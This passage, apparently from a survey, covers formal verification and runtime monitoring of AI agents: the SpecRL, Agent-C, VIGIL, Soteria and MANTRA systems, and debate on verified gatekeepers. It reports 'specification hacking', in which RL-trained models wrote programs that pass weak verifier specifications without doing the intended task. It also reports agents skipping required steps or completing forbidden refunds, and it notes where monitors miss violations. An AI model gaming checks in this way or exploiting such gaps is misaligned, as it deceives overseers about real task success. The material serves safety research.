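The weak specification accepts the last row because the list there is empty, and the specification permits any output when its requirement of a non-empty list is not met. Neither specification is complete, but they score 1/4 and 3/4, so training with these scores favors the second. On a benchmark unlike the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with such scores had a verification success rate about 50 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained only to imitate examples. Its specifications also rejected about 26 percent more of the wrong outputs.

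The same idea works for an agent. Before trusting a proof, one can replace the trained policy with an obviously bad one, such as a policy that always steers right, and confirm that the solver finds a violation. However, the scores in *SpecRL* compare a specification only with the program, not with what the program's author intended. If the program returned the smallest number by mistake, the highest-scoring specification would describe the smallest number.

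### Training against the verifier

Weak specifications do more damage when the verifier's result is used as the training reward. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) gave language models Dafny specifications and rewarded them for programs that passed verification. The verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but part of the gain came from "specification hacking", in which the models wrote programs that the verifier correctly accepted because they met a weak specification, even though they didn't do the intended task.

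Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications and let the models revise their programs after seeing the verifier's messages. On the filtered tasks, the share of programs that passed rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. The difference between this and the first result of 58.1 percent shows that a high pass rate means little until someone has examined the specifications. It doesn't measure how much of the first result was hacking, because both the tasks and the training method had changed.

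Retraining a policy until it passes verification can produce one that passes only because the specification is too weak or the environment model is wrong. For example, if the specification only forbids collisions, a robot that never moves passes.

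## Can such guarantees be given to language-model agents in open environments?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment function. The model writes a tool's name and arguments as text, other software runs the call, and the result is added to the model's next input. A shop's agent, for example, might verify a customer's identity, look up an order and issue a refund. Since 2025, several research groups have used solvers to check such agents. In these checks, the trajectory is a sequence of tool calls, the abstract model describes what each tool does, and the specification constrains the order of the calls and their arguments.

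### Tool contracts as the abstract model

A tool contract consists of a precondition, which must hold before a call, and a postcondition, which holds after it. The shop's contracts might be:

| Tool | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| verify_identity | The customer has an account | The result is true or false |
| get_order | The order exists | The result contains the order's owner and price |
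| refund | The amount is above 0 and at most what the shop still holds | The shop holds that much less, or the call returns an error and nothing changes |

Together the contracts form a transition formula. If held_i is the money that the shop still holds for the order before call i, the refund contract is

```
tool_i = refund  =>  0 < amount_i <= held_i
    and ( held_(i+1) = held_i - amount_i
          or  (error_i and held_(i+1) = held_i) )
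```

The last line covers failed payments. Without it, the contract would leave out a real transition, so the model would not be an over-approximation.

The specification "no refund before identity is verified" becomes a bounded formula once the number of calls is fixed. For three calls, let V(j,i) stand for "call j is verify_identity, its result is true, and its customer is the customer of call i". The formula is then

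```
     tool_1 != refund
and (tool_2 = refund  =>  V(1,2))
and (tool_3 = refund  =>  V(1,3) or V(2,3))
```

Suppose the agent verifies Ana, looks up an order and then refunds Ben. V(1,3) is false because the customers differ, and V(2,3) is false because call 2 is only a lookup. The third line therefore fails. If the refund goes to Ana instead, all three lines hold.

These formulas leave out the policy because a language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can encode one for a solver as whiRL encoded Aurora's 48 neurons. One alternative is to check each call before it runs, much as a shield does. Another is to have the model write a plan small enough to verify.

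### Agent-C: checking each call before the agent issues it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the call-by-call approach with a system named Agent-C. Developers write rules in a small language with terms such as "before" and "after". One rule allows the agent to read an order's details only after it has successfully looked up the customer's ID by email, and only if that ID matches the order's owner. Agent-C gets the owner from the shop's database through read-only functions that the tool developers supply.

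When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far, and Z3 searches for a continuation that satisfies all the rules. Here "satisfiable" is the desired result, because Z3 is searching for a compliant run rather than a violation. If Z3 returns anything else, including "unknown", Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

A refund without an earlier verification fails this check because no later call can change what came before the refund. Opening a file passes under the rule "close every file you open" because the agent can still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the run with an error status. Agent-C can refuse a call but can't make the agent issue one, and its theorem that whole runs comply with the rules applies only to runs that end normally. Agent-C also has no postconditions, so Z3 may find a continuation that depends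 on data that will never occur, and the agent can get stuck.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which another language model plays the customer. With Agent-C, every run followed the rules. The table gives the results for two commercial models from 2025.

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules with Agent-C |
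|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The theorem implies full compliance with the rules as encoded, so that result mainly confirms that the software works. The completion rates are more informative, because a guard could achieve perfect compliance by refusing everything. Completion rose in all four cases. With the open model Qwen3-32B, it roughly doubled on the retail tasks, from 25.5 to 53.3 percent. On the airline tasks with the same model, however, an earlier rule-based monitor called AgentSpec had a slightly higher completion rate than Agent-C, 38.7 percent against 35.8.

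In another 17 retail tasks, the simulated customer wanted something the rules forbid, such as a refund to a different payment method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard carried out the forbidden task in 29 percent of these runs, and no model did so with Agent-C.

With an open model, Agent-C can withdraw part of a call while the model is still writing it. Commercial providers don't expose the word probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again instead. For the small model Qwen3-8B, withdrawing parts of calls used up to 54 percent fewer output tokens than prompting again and raised the completion rate on retail tasks from 36.5 to 42.1 percent. The checks also lengthened tasks with Qwen3-32B, from an average of 333 seconds without a guard to 480 seconds.

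### VIGIL: rules that come from written instructions

Many agents now use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools from third parties. Their rules are written in ordinary language, and some apply across several calls. In one recorded run, an agent processing video from a car's camera estimated how the camera had moved, then used the estimate to find moving objects. The skills required the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent skipped this step. Each call looked correct on its own, and the final output passed its format check.

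*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks such rules against the recorded trace. It turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, an output and a success or failure status. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then translates the written rules into formulas, using only actions and values that occur in the trace. Z3 checks each rule together with the recorded facts in a single query. If the result is "unsatisfiable", the facts contradict the rule, and the unsatisfiable core identifies the call that broke it.

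These queries are easy for Z3 because the trace is finite and all its values are known. VIGIL checks prohibitions and preconditions before a call executes, but waits until the run ends to check rules that require a later action.

Li and colleagues used 152 recorded runs they labeled by hand, 72 with a violation and 80 without. AgentSpec and a similar system, Progent, decide on one proposed call at a time, while the language-model judge reads the whole run.

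| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's 96 percent and Agent-C's 100 percent measure different things. VIGIL's labels come from people who read the original rules, so its score also reflects mistakes in translating those rules and gaps in the record. The score may still be too high, because Li and colleagues left out runs with ambiguous rules or too little evidence. VIGIL's advantage over the language-model judge depends on rules that span several calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge caught 297 with 34.

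A check took 4.4 seconds on average. Translation took 4.05 seconds and the solver stage took 0.27, so storing the translated rules for reuse would remove most of the delay.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills, with harmless substitutes for external commands. It raised 44 alerts, of which they confirmed 34. In a Databricks skill, the agent ran commands without first confirming the required software version. With an NVIDIA skill, an agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs because the skill's written instructions set no limit on retries. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

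### Soteria: verifying a plan and then its execution

A monitor that blocks a tool call may leave the agent with no good next step. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the language model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small program with named stages, tool calls and branches. A verifier can read all of it, so the plan can replace the policy that earlier proofs relied on as the object to verify.

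The verifier, Dafny, checks every path through the plan. Along each path, it adds the postcondition of each call and the condition of each branch to what is known. It then checks that every call's precondition holds, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path satisfies the specification.

In one example, an airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. A plan looks up the reservation, computes its age, and cancels if the result is at most 24 hours. The branches "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover every case, so the plan can't get stuck. But no path checks for flown segments, so Dafny rejects the plan and the language model has to repair it. If repeated repairs fail, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

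The language model may depart from the plan while carrying it out, so a monitor checks each tool call against the contracts and the specification and blocks any that violate them. After a block, the plan shows which steps remain. The monitor also compares each result with the tool's postcondition and stops the run if they disagree, because the proof relied on that contract.

He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks, consisting of 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 longer ones from the Toolathlon benchmark. Soteria had no rule violations, while the best of the other methods followed all the rules in 93 percent of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0 percent of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56.0 percent for the next best method. The retail figures were 90.4 and 46.5 percent.

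Soteria's parts were also added one at a time on the airline tasks. Sub-plans are verified procedures, such as a cancellation, that a larger plan can reuse.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| With verification | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

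Verifying the plan prevented few violations by itself, evidently because the agents didn't follow their plans closely. The monitor eliminated the remaining violations. Sub-plans mainly made verification easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

Plan verification has one advantage over blocking calls, because it can cover actions that must come later. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can't determine at the time of the write whether the agent will do so, but Dafny can check that every path to the end of the plan includes this step.

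He et al. conclude that safety and usefulness need not be traded off, but the Toolathlon results are mixed. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 percent of the Toolathlon tasks, but only 11.6 percent without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 percent, all without a violation, so it completed more tasks within the rules but fewer overall.

### The limits of a compliant trace

If the checking software is correct and every recorded call passes through it, the check guarantees only that the recorded trace satisfies the formula.

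Soteria detects that a tool has broken its contract only after the call, as monitors for physical systems do, and only if the error shows in what the tool returns. A payment tool that reports success without moving any money would pass this check. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If a clerk cancels an order just after Agent-C reads its status, its check will use outdated information.

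A formula may not match the written policy. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but VIGIL's translation dropped the word "bulk" and raised an alarm about a single harmless change. The τ-bench policy lets an agent confirm a customer by email or by name and zip code, while Agent-C's published example accepts only email. Both mistakes make the formula too strict, which becomes visible when it blocks a legitimate action, but a formula that is too weak gives no such warning. While auditing Soteria's results, He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added missing ones, so Soteria's 100 percent refers to the corrected set.

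Such guarantees depend on whether unrecorded effects are harmless. VIGIL missed violations because it records a script as one event, without the individual steps inside it. Rules about tool calls also don't cover the agent's messages, so a shop's agent can follow every such rule and still tell a customer the wrong return deadline.

### MANTRA: looking for errors in the formulas

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second of these problems while building tests for agents. GPT-5.4 reads part of a manual and writes two separate descriptions of it, a world model made of tool contracts and a set of checks that a compliant trace must pass in a particular scenario. Z3 then searches for traces of up to 16 calls on which the two descriptions disagree.

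In their example, a manual covers requests for office hardware. If an item is in stock, the agent should assign a warehouse worker to fetch it and must not order a new one. The world model contains this contract for each step i:

```
tool_i = assign_picker  =>  in_stock_i  and  picker_assigned_(i+1)
```

One of the checks requires an inventory check followed by an assignment:

```
for some i < j:   tool_i = check_inventory  and  tool_j = assign_picker
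```

This is weaker than the refund rule, which applies to every refund. Here one correctly ordered pair is enough, whatever the other calls are.

Z3 searches for two kinds of disagreement between the checks and the world model. First it looks for a trace that passes all the checks but breaks a precondition in the world model, which suggests that the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict. Then, for each check, it looks for a trace that the world model allows and that fails only that check, which suggests that the check is unnecessary. A language model decides which side to repair, and Z3 runs again. If conflicts remain after five rounds, a person can review them.

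This process produced 703 candidate tests in six domains, with manuals of up to 16,644 words. Anand and colleagues kept 285 that had passed automatic validation and their own inspection. They found no case in which the same mistake appeared in both descriptions. Such a mistake is still possible because one language model wrote both descriptions from the same text, and Z3 would find no conflict between them. Agreement between the descriptions is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the formulas match the manual. The check also misses disagreements that take more than 16 calls to appear.

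Anand and colleagues ran six language models on the tests, five times each, and none complied reliably. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76 percent involved a call the agent never made. A monitor can block a later call that depends on the missing one, but it can't supply a final step the agent leaves out.

### The dispute over models of the world

A shop's tools are software, so their developers can describe them quite precisely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes the same approach for AI systems that affect the physical world and society. The approach combines a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that either proves that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

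Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that no adequate symbolic model of the physical or social world exists. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had a formal guarantee against certain internal bugs, but the guarantee didn't cover the landing or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one analysis software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk.

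The threats that worry AI safety researchers most are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The model would also need the body's initial state, but a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. For misinformation, it is unclear what to simulate at all, because a chatbot's answer can end up anywhere and a true statement can mislead out of context.

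Dickson also argues that proofs about drones or DNA synthesizers would be so valuable that they would already exist if they were practical. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology alone would take "a thousand years of progress". He welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

One reply, published with Dickson's essay, is that the proposals are narrower than this. Proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require a simulation of the human body. The theory of abstraction partly supports this reply, because a safety proof needs only an over-approximation, not an exact prediction. But to be certain of covering every effect of an unknown virus, a model of human biology would have to allow for harm from almost any sequence, so a proof of harmlessness would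 fail. Narrow specifications about machines and software therefore seem feasible, while "causes no harm" does not. A synthesizer that satisfies the narrow specification could still make a dangerous pathogen that isn't on the list.

Another reply is that AI can automate much of the proving. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into Python code, and Dafny proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but uses it to argue that very capable AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as unsafe medicines are. Addition has an exact definition, however. Automation makes proofs easier to produce, but it doesn't provide the missing facts about viruses or societies.

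### Safeguarded AI and foundation world models

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple originally led. Its aims in 2024 were to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

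In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), the program's leadership said it had stopped a planned strand of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the same abilities soon. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, reports that ARIA moved £18 million from that strand to open-source tools for modeling and proof. It also reports that ARIA judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely and turned to making society more resilient instead.

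The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the thing to be proved correct is itself software. Ammann points to an earlier US program in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Energy grids, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools improve. The current program runs until the end of 2027. Its new starting point is close to the kind of verification that Hatfield-Dodds favors, but it still aims to model physical systems. Ammann also notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

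Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that agents should build and correct their own world models as they go. The agent would keep estimating how much its model differs from the environment in each region, and a verifier would use that estimate to decide which of the agent's plans to trust. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. The robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use the shortcut, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

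When the environment changes, a language model would write a new world model as a small program. A verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples. The robot would then act, collect data and revise the program. If a corridor is blocked, for example, the robot could plan a new route after a few observations without retraining.

This is a research agenda without experiments, and it depends on good estimates of model error. Delgrange describes current estimates as conservative and notes that they often assume the data never change. In the earlier experiments with Doom and a grid world, which Delgrange took part in, the error bounds were far too loose to guarantee anything.
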